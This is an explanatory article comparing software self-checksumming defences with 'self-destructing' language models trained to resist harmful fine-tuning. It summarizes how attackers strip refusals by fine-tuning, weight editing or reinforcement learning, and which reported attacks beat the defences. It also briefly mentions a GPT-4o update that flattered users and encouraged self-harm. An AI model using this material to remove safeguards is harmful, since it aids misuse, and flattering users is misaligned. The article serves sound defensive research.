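# Assumptions about the attacker's environment in self-checking code and self-destructing models

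## Self-checking code, open-weight models and what their holder controls

Self-checking code computes checksums over its own instructions while it runs, to detect changes to them. A self-destructing model is an AI model, usually a language model, trained so that further training for a harmful purpose ruins its general ability. Self-checking code grew out of copy protection, and researchers published advanced versions around 2002. The idea of a self-destructing model dates from 2023. The difficulty with both is that the developer has to finish the protection before release, and it then has to work on a machine the attacker owns.

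Software security calls this opponent the "man at the end". In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) surveyed 571 papers on hiding the workings of programs. They describe an attacker who fully controls the system and can use debuggers, emulators and custom operating systems. They think such an attacker always succeeds given enough time and resources, so the realistic aim is to make the attack cost more than it returns. According to *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023), the defender can rely only on protections inside the software itself and on remote servers. A downloaded AI model can run without contacting any server, so its developer has only the protections inside it.

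### Instructions, memory and checksums

A program is a list of instructions, encoded as numbers and stored in the computer's memory, where every location has an address. To run the program, the processor fetches the numbers at an address and carries out the instructions they encode. The program can also read those same numbers as ordinary data, which lets it inspect itself.

A checksum reduces a stretch of memory to one value. The simplest kind adds up the numbers stored there. If four bytes hold 12, 7, 30 and 5, the checksum is 54, and an attacker who changes the 7 to a 9 turns it into 56. Serious designs use better arithmetic, because addition misses changes that cancel out. The developer works out the correct value when building the program, and the running program computes it again. In the stronger designs that *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster,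 van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) examines, a wrong value ideally causes an obscure failure much later, so that the attacker has trouble finding the check.

### Parameters, loss and fine-tuning

An AI model consists mostly of numbers too, called parameters or weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A comparatively short program combines them with an input to produce an output. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The model is usually written f_θ, where θ stands for all the parameters and f for the function they compute.

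Training requires a measure of error, the loss. Language models generally use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, records for each parameter how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

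θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The line above is the simplest optimizer. Adam, a popular alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on new data. Full fine-tuning may change every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, leaves each large parameter matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a correction of rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

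Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the same procedure can undo that training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

### One function, many sets of parameters

Two models can have different parameters and still behave identically on every input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to the parameters that does not change the function. One example is swapping two internal units of a network along with all their connections. Another is scaling up the weights entering a unit and scaling down those leaving it, which works for units that pass positive signals through unchanged and block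 negative ones. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes much of the redundancy in large networks to such symmetries.

Someone who only uses the model cannot see the difference, but it affects training. For example, suppose a network has a single unit, whose output is v × max(0, w × x). The version with w = 2 and v = 3 gives the same output for every input as the version with w = 20 and v = 0.3, and both give 6 when x = 1. One step of gradient descent to lower the output at x = 1, with a learning rate of 0.01, reduces it to 5.87 in the first version and 2.00 in the second. The results differ because gradient descent acts on the parameters, which are different even though the function is the same.

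### What the weight holder controls

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off external filters that screen its inputs or outputs.

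The term weight holder, as used here, means someone who has the parameters and controls all further computation on them. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service has much less. That customer supplies data, and the provider runs the training and can inspect or refuse the job. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, write the weight holder's attack as

θ_atk = A(θ_def; D_atk, L_atk, η, T)

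where θ_def is the protected model as released, D_atk the attacker's data, L_atk the loss the attacker chooses to minimize, η the learning rate, T the duration and A the training algorithm. Most of the holder's powers appear in this formula.

- The holder picks the data: which examples, how many, and whether to mix harmless ones in with the harmful.
- The objective is also open. It can reward harmful answers alone or several things at once.
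- So is the optimizer, with its learning rate and every other setting.
- Training can last ten steps or ten million. If a run wrecks the model, the holder reloads the original file and tries again, having lost only the computing time. "Self-destruction" in this field never destroys the last copy.
- Before training starts, the holder can rewrite the parameters into other numbers that compute the same function.
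- Nor does training have to start from the released parameters. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, the paper that introduced the idea, acknowledge that an attacker could reset parts of the network, at the price of throwing away some of what made it worth having. An attacker could also train a different model altogether and use the protected one only as a source of outputs.

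The last two are easy to overlook because θ_def is given in the formula and most people read it as the starting point for training.

Money, skill and data still limit the holder. A typical open-weight release leaves out the training data and training code, and Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore expect this kind of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. It is already common with smaller models. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

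They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the work onerous. De Sutter and colleagues describe much the same compromise for ordinary software. Henderson and colleagues consider a defence sufficient when an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the protected model. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called the technical means of reducing risk from open-weight models immature.

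### When an attack succeeds

To judge a defence one has to know what the attacker wants, and it is more than a model that says harmful things. Zloczower and colleagues state two conditions. Harmful loss, L_h, is the model's prediction error on harmful answers, so a low value means that the model produces them readily. Capability loss, L_c, is its prediction error on ordinary tasks, and a low value means that it is still useful. The attack succeeds only if

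L_h(θ_atk) ≤ τ_h and L_c(θ_atk) ≤ τ_c

on examples kept out of the training, where τ_h and τ_c are the highest losses the attacker can accept.

| | Low capability loss | High capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| High harmful loss | The model as released, or an attack that got nowhere | A broken model that does not serve the harmful purpose either |
| Low harmful loss | Successful attack | Self-destruction: harmful but incoherent |

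A self-destructing model is supposed to end up in the bottom right cell. There it readily produces the kind of text it used to refuse, but the defender still succeeds because the model is little help to the attacker. Someone who wants help breaking into a computer network must already have harmful examples to fine-tune the model on. The model could help them by going beyond those examples, such as by answering a new question correctly or noticing that a plan will not work. Doing so takes general abilities, and if fine-tuning has destroyed them, the model can only imitate the examples the attacker already had.

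The attacker sets the thresholds, which complicates any claim that a defence works. Someone with a narrow purpose might accept a model that can no longer handle French or arithmetic. The attacker's alternatives also matter, so Henderson and colleagues compare the best results an attacker can get from the protected model and from a network whose parameters start at random, given the same harmful data and the same budget for trying out settings. If the protected model does no better, it has saved the attacker no data.

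More fundamentally, these defences are fragile because safety training mostly suppresses a model's abilities without erasing them. Parameters that meet both of the attacker's conditions therefore generally exist, as Zloczower and colleagues observe. A defence that leaves the abilities in place can only influence whether the attacker's training reaches those parameters, so its success depends on how the attacker trains.

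### Assumptions about the environment

Engineers have long had to separate what a product does from what it assumes about its surroundings. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating computer security, lets a developer list assumptions about the operational environment, such as that the customer will keep the device in a room built to limit electromagnetic emissions. Evaluators take these as true and do not test them. If one is false, the product may not provide all of its protection. The standard forbids such assumptions about the product's own behaviour, because the evaluation is meant to test that behaviour. Software engineering makes a similar distinction. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson use the term "domain assumption" for a description of the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", a definition reproduced in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*.

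An assumption about the environment is a condition that a protection needs but cannot enforce. In the standard's examples, someone friendly makes the condition hold, such as a customer who locks the room or trains the staff. On an attacker's machine, only the attacker can do that, and the attacker gains by breaking the assumption.

Self-checking code relies on the assumption that when a program reads an address as data, it gets the same bytes that the processor fetches from that address as instructions. Wurster and colleagues write this as D(x) = I(x) and call it an implicit assumption of the designs they studied. Self-destructing models rely on the assumption that the attacker will train the released parameters in much the same way as the attack simulated, explicitly or implicitly, in the defence's training objective. The developer has to predict the attack because nobody can list every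 possible attacker.

The first assumption is a single claim about hardware, and every program that checksummed its own instructions in memory depended on it. Someone who controlled the operating system could make it false for all of them without working out how any one program hid its checks. The second is a looser set of guesses about a person's choices, and these vary from one defence to another. It is therefore less clear whether a single method could defeat every self-destructing model or whether an attacker would need a different one for each.

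## Self-checking code and the assumption that memory reads match execution

A program that requires a serial number may have a long registration procedure, but a single branch instruction usually determines whether it unlocks. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, point out that a cracker can defeat the whole procedure by replacing that branch. The program can detect the replacement by checksumming the code around the branch.

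### How a program checks itself

In a self-check, a program reads the bytes of part of its own code, computes their checksum, compares it with the correct value, and responds if the two differ. Chang and Atallah call a small piece of code that does this a guard.

Their sample guard checks the code without a visible comparison. It subtracts the correct checksum from the register (a storage slot inside the processor) that the program uses to find its local variables, then adds the code bytes back. Suppose the register holds 1,000 and the code bytes are the earlier 12, 7, 30 and 5, whose checksum is 54. The subtraction leaves 946, the additions bring it back to 1,000, and the program carries on. If an attacker has changed the 7 to a 9, the register ends at 1,002. The program then reads its variables from the wrong place and crashes, possibly far from the guard.

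An attacker who finds a single guard can remove it, so Chang and Atallah used many. Their guards can protect one another in a cycle, which forces the attacker to disable all of them at once. Other guards repair code by overwriting it with a clean copy before it runs. Chang and Atallah built a system that automatically inserts guards into finished Windows programs, and one program they show has 307. When each guard ran only once, all three programs they timed slowed by less than 5%. Guards that ran every time the program reached them, including inside busy loops, slowed programs by up to 32%.

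Horne, Matheson, Sheehan and Tarjan presented a similar design at the same workshop. Its checking pieces, which they call testers, cover overlapping areas. Wurster and colleagues write that the program can also use the checksums in its ordinary calculations, so an attacker who deletes a tester has to supply the right value in its place.

Chang and Atallah expected this flexibility to prevent what they called "wholesale" attacks. A developer could arrange the guards differently in every copy of a program, so an attacker who had broken one copy would have to start again with the next.

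### What a correct checksum establishes

As before, D(x) is what the program reads at address x and I(x) is what the processor executes from there. Write O(x) for the byte that the developer originally put at x. The developer wants I(x) = O(x) at every address from a to b, the range under protection. The program has no direct view of I(x). It can only test whether

C(D(a), …, D(b)) = C(O(a), …, O(b))

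where C is the checksum function. If C is a good function, a match makes it very likely that D(x) = O(x) throughout the range. To get from there to I(x) = O(x), the developer also needs

D(x) = I(x) for every x from a to b.

A better checksum function strengthens the inference that the bytes read are unmodified, but not the inference that the processor executes those same bytes. The second inference seems safe on an ordinary computer, because a program's code sits in one place in memory and anything that reads that place should find the same bytes. In the first version of their paper, from November 2004, Wurster and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, all self-checksumming proposals relied on it.

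### How the attack separated reads from execution

Programs use virtual addresses. The operating system decides which physical memory each address maps to, and the processor translates the address whenever the program accesses memory. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in a small, fast store. Most processors have separate stores for instructions and data because programs access the two in different patterns. Normally both stores map a given address to the same physical memory. But the operating system controls the translations, and attackers control the operating system on their own machines.

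Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji used this to put two copies of the program behind one set of addresses. Data reads went to an intact copy and instruction fetches to an altered one. With the four bytes from before, and an attacker who has changed the second, the situation looks like this:

| Address | Read as data, D(x) | Fetched for execution, I(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 101 | 7 | 9 |
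| 102 | 30 | 30 |
| 103 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 54 | 56 |

The guard computes 54, which is the correct value, while the processor executes the altered instruction at address 101.

They built the attack for the UltraSparc, a processor in Sun workstations, by modifying the Linux operating system. They tested it on a program with a representative checksumming scheme and changed the program's behaviour without triggering the check. For the x86 processors in most personal computers, they used an older feature that divides memory into segments with separate starting points for code and data. Neither method was practical on PowerPC, AMD64 or ARM processors.

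*Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (2005), a companion journal paper by Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, then described a more general version that also covers these three. It needs only the separate translation stores, which most modern processors have for speed. They name MIPS as an exception because it does not distinguish between reading code and reading data. However, they had implemented only the UltraSparc and segment-based x86 versions, and the x86 one was incomplete. For the other processors, they relied on an analysis of how each manages memory.

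On the UltraSparc, the attack added six instructions, which the processor executed only when it needed a new translation for a data read. Van Oorschot and colleagues put the overhead at less than 0.1%. This speed made the attack new. An emulator, a program that imitates a processor in software, could already distinguish reads from fetches and return different results for them, but emulators are slow. Chang and Atallah's guards were light enough to protect programs that could not tolerate that slowdown. Those programs had been fairly safe from emulation, but they were exposed to the faster attack.

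### Why more guards did not help

Adding guards makes sense if the attacker has to remove them one at a time. If an attacker removes any given guard cleanly 99% of the time, the chance of removing all 307 cleanly is 0.99 to the power of 307, or just under 5%. But if every data read returns intact code, all 307 guards pass, even if the attacker doesn't know they exist. The guards' failures are not independent, because every guard relies on data reads to check the code.

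Mutual protection also fails, because a guard that inspects its neighbour reads the neighbour's intact copy. Repair guards should fail too, because writing to memory is also a data access. A repair guard would overwrite the intact copy with identical bytes and leave the altered copy unchanged.

Using digital signatures instead of simple checksums did not prevent the attack either. In 1996 David Aucsmith proposed protecting a program with a small core that decrypts itself as it runs and verifies digital signatures over the rest of the code. Such signatures are far harder to forge than a sum of bytes, but the core still reads the code as data to verify them, and Wurster and colleagues count the design among those their attack defeats.

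Some designers had focused on hiding the checks. Cullen Linn and colleagues disguised how a program calculates the addresses it reads, so that someone studying the code would not recognize a check. Van Oorschot and colleagues answer that the processor redirects the read however the program calculated the address. They add that a slightly modified attack could record which instructions read code, and so reveal the hidden checks. Chang and Atallah had suggested mixing code and data in memory to blur the boundary between them. The processor does not depend on that boundary, because it classifies each access by whether it will execute the bytes or treat them as data.

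A program could also try to detect the attack. It cannot inspect the operating system's translation tables, but it may notice side effects of a particular version of the attack. Wurster and colleagues expected this to lead to an arms race that favours attackers, because they can change their tools faster than a vendor can update software already on customers' machines.

The result was the wholesale attack that Chang and Atallah had hoped to rule out. An attacker needed one tool per operating system, and it worked on any program that checksummed its own code. The guards could differ in number, position and arrangement from copy to copy without making any difference, since the tool did not interact with them. It attacked the premise they shared. (Whether one method could defeat every self-destructing model depends partly on whether those models have a premise in common too.)

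### Writing to code and then running it

Wurster and colleagues identified two possible defenses. A protection could stop treating code as data, or it could make it impractical for the attacker to keep track of which memory accesses are instruction fetches and which are data reads. Jonathon Giffin, Mihai Christodorescu and Louis Kruger took the second approach in *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*, also from 2005.

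Their program tests whether memory reads match execution by changing one of its own instructions, then both reading it back and running it. Suppose an instruction returns 1, and the program overwrites it with one that returns 2. Without the attack, the program reads back the new instruction, runs it and gets 2. Under the attack, the write goes to the copy used for data reads. The program still reads back the new instruction, but running it returns 1 because the processor is executing from the other copy.

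Giffin and colleagues found that their defense added less than a microsecond to each checksum on three families of processor. They concluded that an attacker could still escape detection, but only with special hardware or by interpreting the program's instructions in software. The defense therefore forces an attacker without special hardware back to the slow emulation that the 2005 attack had made unnecessary. This protects a program only if the attacker cares about speed. At a fiftieth of normal speed, a cracked video game would be unplayable, but a cracked tax calculator might still be usable.

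The method also needs permission to write to code, which operating systems often deny because intruders exploit it. In *Towards integral binary execution*, Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2007) accept that self-modifying code defends against the attack, but object that it depends on low-level processor details and may not be practical in the long run.

Later work also found a way around the speed problem. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, recorded the instructions a program executed and followed the values that came from its code bytes. Where such a value affected what the program did next, they had probably found a check. Self-modifying code does not interfere with this method, because the recording includes the modifications. Tracing in this detail is slow, but an attacker has to do it only while searching for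 the checks. After removing them, the attacker can run the altered program at normal speed.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on their own implementations of designs from the research literature, so how well it works against commercial protections is less clear. The method requires that the program do all its own checking and that the attacker be able to observe the whole execution. They do not claim that their attack is stronger than the 2005 one. Self-modifying code stops the 2005 attack but does not affect theirs, and the 2005 attack may still work when their two requirements are not met.

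### Checking what the code did

Some protections check a program's execution instead of reading its code. In *Oblivious hashing*, Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues (2002) had already proposed adding instructions that feed the results of a program's calculations into a hash, a kind of checksum, as it runs. Suppose a program multiplies 6 by 7 whenever it starts, so the hash takes in 42. If an attacker changes the multiplication to an addition, the hash takes in 13 instead and comes out wrong. This happens even if a data read would return an unmodified copy of the code, because the hash depends on results from the copy that ran. Wurster and colleagues say that checks of this kind "appear to be immune" to their attack.

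However, the developer has to know the right results beforehand, which is possible for 6 times 7 but not for a price the user is about to type in. In 2018 *Practical Integrity Protection with Oblivious Hashing* reported that the method cannot cover code that depends on unpredictable data or branches, and that this can be a large part of a program. The paper extends the method to instructions that depend on unpredictable branches. For instructions that depend on unpredictable data, it falls back on ordinary self-checking, which reads code from memory and so protects them only if D(x) = I(x). The combination slowed programs that do not use the processor heavily by 66%, whereas Chang and Atallah reported a slowdown of a few per cent for guards that each ran only once.

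Oblivious hashing also lets an attacker look for the hashing instructions and delete them. Jacob and colleagues tried to prevent this by making instructions overlap, so that one byte belongs to two instructions and an attacker who changes one instruction damages the other. The overlap also lets the hash cover the instruction bytes that actually execute. The technique works only on processors whose instructions vary in length, where the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading.

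In the dissertation *Strengthened, Composable, and Quantifiable Software Integrity Protection* (2021), which includes the 2018 work, Ahmadvand concludes that no "silver-bullet" defence exists against someone who controls the machine. Each protection makes certain attacks on certain parts of a program harder, so Ahmadvand proposes rating protections by how likely an attacker is to find the checks and how many steps it takes to disable them.

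### Timing the checksum

A third family of protections relies on a trusted outside computer that times the response. In *Pioneer* (2005), by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, this computer sends the machine being checked a random number, so that the machine can't prepare its answer in advance. The machine must then compute a checksum from the number and the checking code and return it within a time limit. An attacker can still try to run altered code while checksumming a correct copy stored elsewhere, but the extra work takes time. If it made a one-second calculation 5% longer, the answer would arrive 50 milliseconds late. Using a version for the Intel Pentium IV Xeon, the researchers built a tool that detected every publicly known rootkit, a type of hidden malicious software, for the then current series of Linux.

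The time limit works only if the trusted computer can predict how long an honest answer takes. Seshadri and colleagues therefore assume that the suspect machine's exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay are known, and that nobody has sped up the processor or altered the hardware. They also assume that the machine cannot pass the problem to a faster computer. The attacker must also be unable to write a faster version of the checksum code, because the time saved could offset the time the deception adds. Seshadri and colleagues designed the code to be as fast as possible, but they say that proving no faster version exists is an open problem.

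Those conditions can hold when a company checks its own server for an intruder, but not when a customer tries to break the copy protection on a program they bought, since the customer can change the processor or borrow a faster computer.

Critics disputed the scheme even in the setting it was designed for. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post published the same month as the Pioneer paper, argues that existing VMware software, which runs a whole operating system inside another, already showed that Pioneer was vulnerable. The post accuses Pioneer's designers of dismissing this possibility because of unfounded assumptions about how such software works. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) later attacked two related schemes, SWATT and ICE, on commercial sensors, and argued that both would be difficult to fix.

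Research on outside verification has continued for small devices with fixed, known hardware. Surminski, for instance, presents a software-only scheme for embedded systems that must meet strict deadlines. But a developer who sells a program to strangers does not know what hardware it will run on, and many of the buyers' machines may never connect to a server that could time them.

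## How self-destructing models are trained against a predicted attacker

A self-destructing model contains no guard. During fine-tuning, the computer runs the attacker's training program, and the model only supplies the parameters that the program changes, so the developer cannot make the model detect an attack or respond to one. But the developer can choose the parameters from which the attack starts, and looks for ones that let the model work normally but from which harmful training produces a useless model.

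To find them, the developer has to predict how the attacker will train. In some designs, the developer's program runs a practice attack and measures the result. In others, the prediction is only implicit in the training loss. Either way, the defence has a simulated attacker, described by the loss it lowers, its horizon (the number of steps it runs), its optimizer and the parameters it starts from.

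### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues called their aim task blocking. They wanted a model that stays good at its intended tasks but is as hard to adapt to one harmful task as an untrained network. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs a practice attack of K fine-tuning steps on the harmful task, starting from the current parameters. It then changes those starting parameters so that the same attack would do worse:

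θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_d − (1/K) Σ ℓ_k)

Here ℓ_d is the error on the desired task, and ℓ_k is the error on the harmful task after k steps of the practice attack. The minus sign in front of the sum means the update raises the harmful errors. At the same time, the algorithm strengthens the practice attacker by training its learning rate and final layer.

The MLAC experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender. All the pronouns were replaced first, because otherwise an untrained network could learn the harmful task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left almost nothing to protect. When a task has only two possible answers, a classifier that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since the attacker can swap the labels.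 The algorithm therefore gives the practice attacker the best available correction to its outputs before measuring the error.

MLAC's practice attack was necessary, but it could be much shorter than the real one. With a practice attack of 16 steps, the protected model was about as useful for identifying gender as a network with random parameters, even though the real attackers could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings. With no practice steps, MLAC reduces to an older technique (apart from the correction), and that technique did nothing to stop the attackers.

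That is encouraging for the developer, who cannot know how long an attacker will train. But like the practice attacker, these real attackers used ordinary fine-tuning for a single narrow task, and the model they attacked was tiny. Henderson and colleagues left larger models and stronger adversaries to future work.

MLAC is also not self-destructing in the present sense of the term, although the term comes from the same paper. It only makes the harmful task hard to learn, while later designs also damage the model's other abilities if an attacker trains it on that task.

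### SEAM and opposed gradients

SEAM, the design that Wang and colleagues propose, works with two gradients: g_h, the gradient of the harmful loss, and g_c, the gradient of the capability loss. An attacker who takes one step to lower the harmful loss changes the parameters by −ηg_h. If the step is small, the capability loss becomes approximately

L_c(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η(g_h · g_c)

The dot product g_h · g_c is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and harmful training then improves ordinary performance as well. When it is negative, every step towards harm makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM pushes it down by minimizing the cosine similarity of the gradients, which runs from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are exactly opposed:

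L_sd = (g_h · g_c) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖)

The full loss is L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd. L_ul is the harmful loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing it makes harmful answers less likely at release, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back, and each step damages the model. L_up is the prediction error on refusals and keeps the model's behaviour stable. Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Without L_sd, attacks left general ability largely intact. Without L_ul, the damage was smaller, and without L_up, the defence itself reduced the model's performance to roughly the level of guessing.

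Minimizing L_sd is computationally demanding because the developer needs to know how each gradient changes as the parameters change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full table of those changes would have about 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid building this table by computing the gradients again at nearby parameter values and taking the difference.

SEAM's loss implies an attacker that takes one very small step of plain gradient descent on harmful answers, starting from the released parameters, but SEAM never runs a practice attack. Real attacks take hundreds of steps or more. The formula doesn't require the gradients to stay opposed for that long, so only experiments can show whether they do.

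### How SEAM fared against its designers' attacks

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. SEAM only slightly reduced the model's performance in ordinary use. The average score on four general tests was 50.8% with SEAM and 51.6% without it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the protected model got 17.3% right and the unprotected one 18.8%.

The standard attack trained the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's responses to harmful prompts, and capability is the average score on the four general tests.

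| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the three lower rates the protected model mostly stays safe and loses some ability. At the two highest it collapses. Its capability falls to about what guessing would score, and its answers turn into strings of disconnected short words. (Attempts to repair a collapsed copy with 10,000 examples barely helped, though an attacker can simply reload the original.)

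Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its capability above 30. They varied the attack on Llama-2-7B, using up to 10,000 examples and 25,000 steps, two optimizers, and both full and low-rank fine-tuning. None of these attacks met both conditions, so training against a predicted attack of one small step protected the model from attacks thousands of steps long.

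Three results elsewhere in the paper, though, meet the criterion. In one test, Wang and colleagues built the defence from seven categories of harmful data and attacked it with the other seven. The weakest attack, at a learning rate of 0.00002, left the model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and a capability of 49.7. They say SEAM remained effective in this test, and the breach was small. The same attack raised the unprotected model's harmfulness to 27.1, and stronger attacks on the protected model brought its harmfulness down to 1.5 or less. Still, the breach occurred when the attacker's data differed from the developer's and the training was too gentle to cause a collapse.

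The other two cases involve newer Llama models. One attack on a 3-billion-parameter model ended with a harmfulness of 17.5 and a capability of 40.4. One on an 8-billion-parameter model ended with a harmfulness of 12.6 and a capability of 35.5. The second result would probably disappoint an attacker, because the model's capability was 55.2 before the attack and a capability of 30 is only slightly better than guessing.

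The result was different when 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary. The unprotected model reached a harmfulness of 76.6 and the SEAM model only 9.5, but the SEAM model's capability was 50.8, compared with 50.9 before the attack. Wang and colleagues write that utility degrades in proportion to the harmful share, though it hardly changed at 20%, the highest share they tried.

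The model resisted this attack without self-destructing, which the opposed gradients may explain. If g_h and g_c were equally long and exactly opposed, a batch with four ordinary examples for every harmful one would push the model, on balance, towards ordinary ability and away from harm. The ordinary examples therefore help keep the model safe, but they also preserve the capability that the trap is supposed to destroy.

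One attack in the paper uses no training and instead edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusing. It succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the unprotected model. Extra training on more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. Opposed gradients do not protect against this attack because the edit does not follow the harmful gradient.

### CTRAP and one simulated step

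*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), short for "collapse trap", gives a different argument for self-destruction. Yi and colleagues tested two defences that try to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Both slowed an attack at first, but after about 400 steps the protected models had learned the harmful material roughly as well as an unprotected one. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which these defences leave in place, so they target that ability.

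They define a collapse loss, ℓ_col, as the model's prediction error when the correct next word is always the same fixed word, whatever came before. It is low for a model that answers everything with "error error error". The training objective is

L_align(θ) + λℓ_col(θ − α∇L_h(θ))

L_align is the usual loss for safe and helpful behaviour. The second term is the collapse loss after one step of harmful training, of size α. The developer adjusts θ to make both terms small, so that the released model is useful but would stop being useful after one such step.

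CTRAP's practice attack is a single step of plain gradient descent on harmful answers, starting from the model's current parameters. The attacks in the tests were longer and used AdamW. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 harmful examples brought its harmfulness score to 65.5 without a special defence and to 11.3 with CTRAP. One sample response from an attacked CTRAP model soon becomes the word "error" repeated over and over.

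Yi and colleagues also varied the size of the practice step, α. With α = 0.1, an attack with 100 harmful examples left a harmfulness score of 2.2. The score was 8.4 with a step half as long and 12.2 with one a tenth as long. It was 10.8 with a step five times as long and 10.5 with one ten times as long. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size imitates the real attack badly. The differences are only about 6 to 10 points and come from one small attack, but shorter and longer steps both gave higher scores, so a bigger practice attack isn't necessarily safer.

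CTRAP is designed for fine-tuning services. The provider chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the starting point, so it can make most of the attacker's setup match the prediction, which a developer who publishes the weights cannot do.

### SDD and irrelevant answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use only ordinary fine-tuning in *SDD* ("self-degraded defense"). They pair about 8,000 harmful requests with well-written but unrelated answers. For instance, they pair a request for help cyberbullying a child with a biography of J.K. Rowling. A filter replaces any answer that is relevant to the request. The developer trains the model on these pairs, with the usual prediction error as the loss, and then releases it.

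It is less obvious why this should hurt an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as maximizing

P(y_c ≻ y_o | x)

which is the probability that, for a request x, the harmful answer y_c beats y_o, the answer the model gave before the attack. Raising it makes y_o less likely. In an ordinary safe model y_o is a refusal, so the attacker loses only refusals. In an SDD model y_o is a good piece of writing. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to teach the model to avoid good writing, and the damage to spread to everything it does.

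That last step is the weak one, because a model could stop answering cyberbullying requests with a biography of Rowling and still write one when asked about her. The theorem shows that general ability falls under certain conditions, but not that every attack meets them. The prediction is also narrower than the paper's description of the attacker, who can use any data and any loss. It specifies only that the attack moves the model away from its original answers, not which optimizer it uses or how many steps it takes.

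The collapse occurred in their experiments. A protected Llama-2-7B chat model scored 47.0% on MMLU, a broad four-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. It scored 29.3% after fine-tuning on harmful data and 49.1% after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The comparison does not include an unprotected model fine-tuned on the same harmful data, so it does not show how much of the drop SDD caused. Wang and colleagues' unprotected models lost very little ability in similar attacks, which suggests that SDD caused most of the drop.

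### Token Buncher and attackers who use rewards

The attacker predicted in SEAM, CTRAP and SDD has harmful answers and trains the model to reproduce them. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs harmful requests but no harmful answers, because the model writes several answers to each request, a separate scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning with equal computing budgets and found reinforcement learning more dangerous. Reinforcement learning removed refusals more reliably, and performance on ordinary tasks dropped 25.2% less. It also did 50.1% better than imitation on a test of harmful tasks that need specialist knowledge and reasoning.

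Their defence exploits the fact that reinforcement learning needs answers that differ. A common version of the method, GRPO, gives answer i the weight

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ_R

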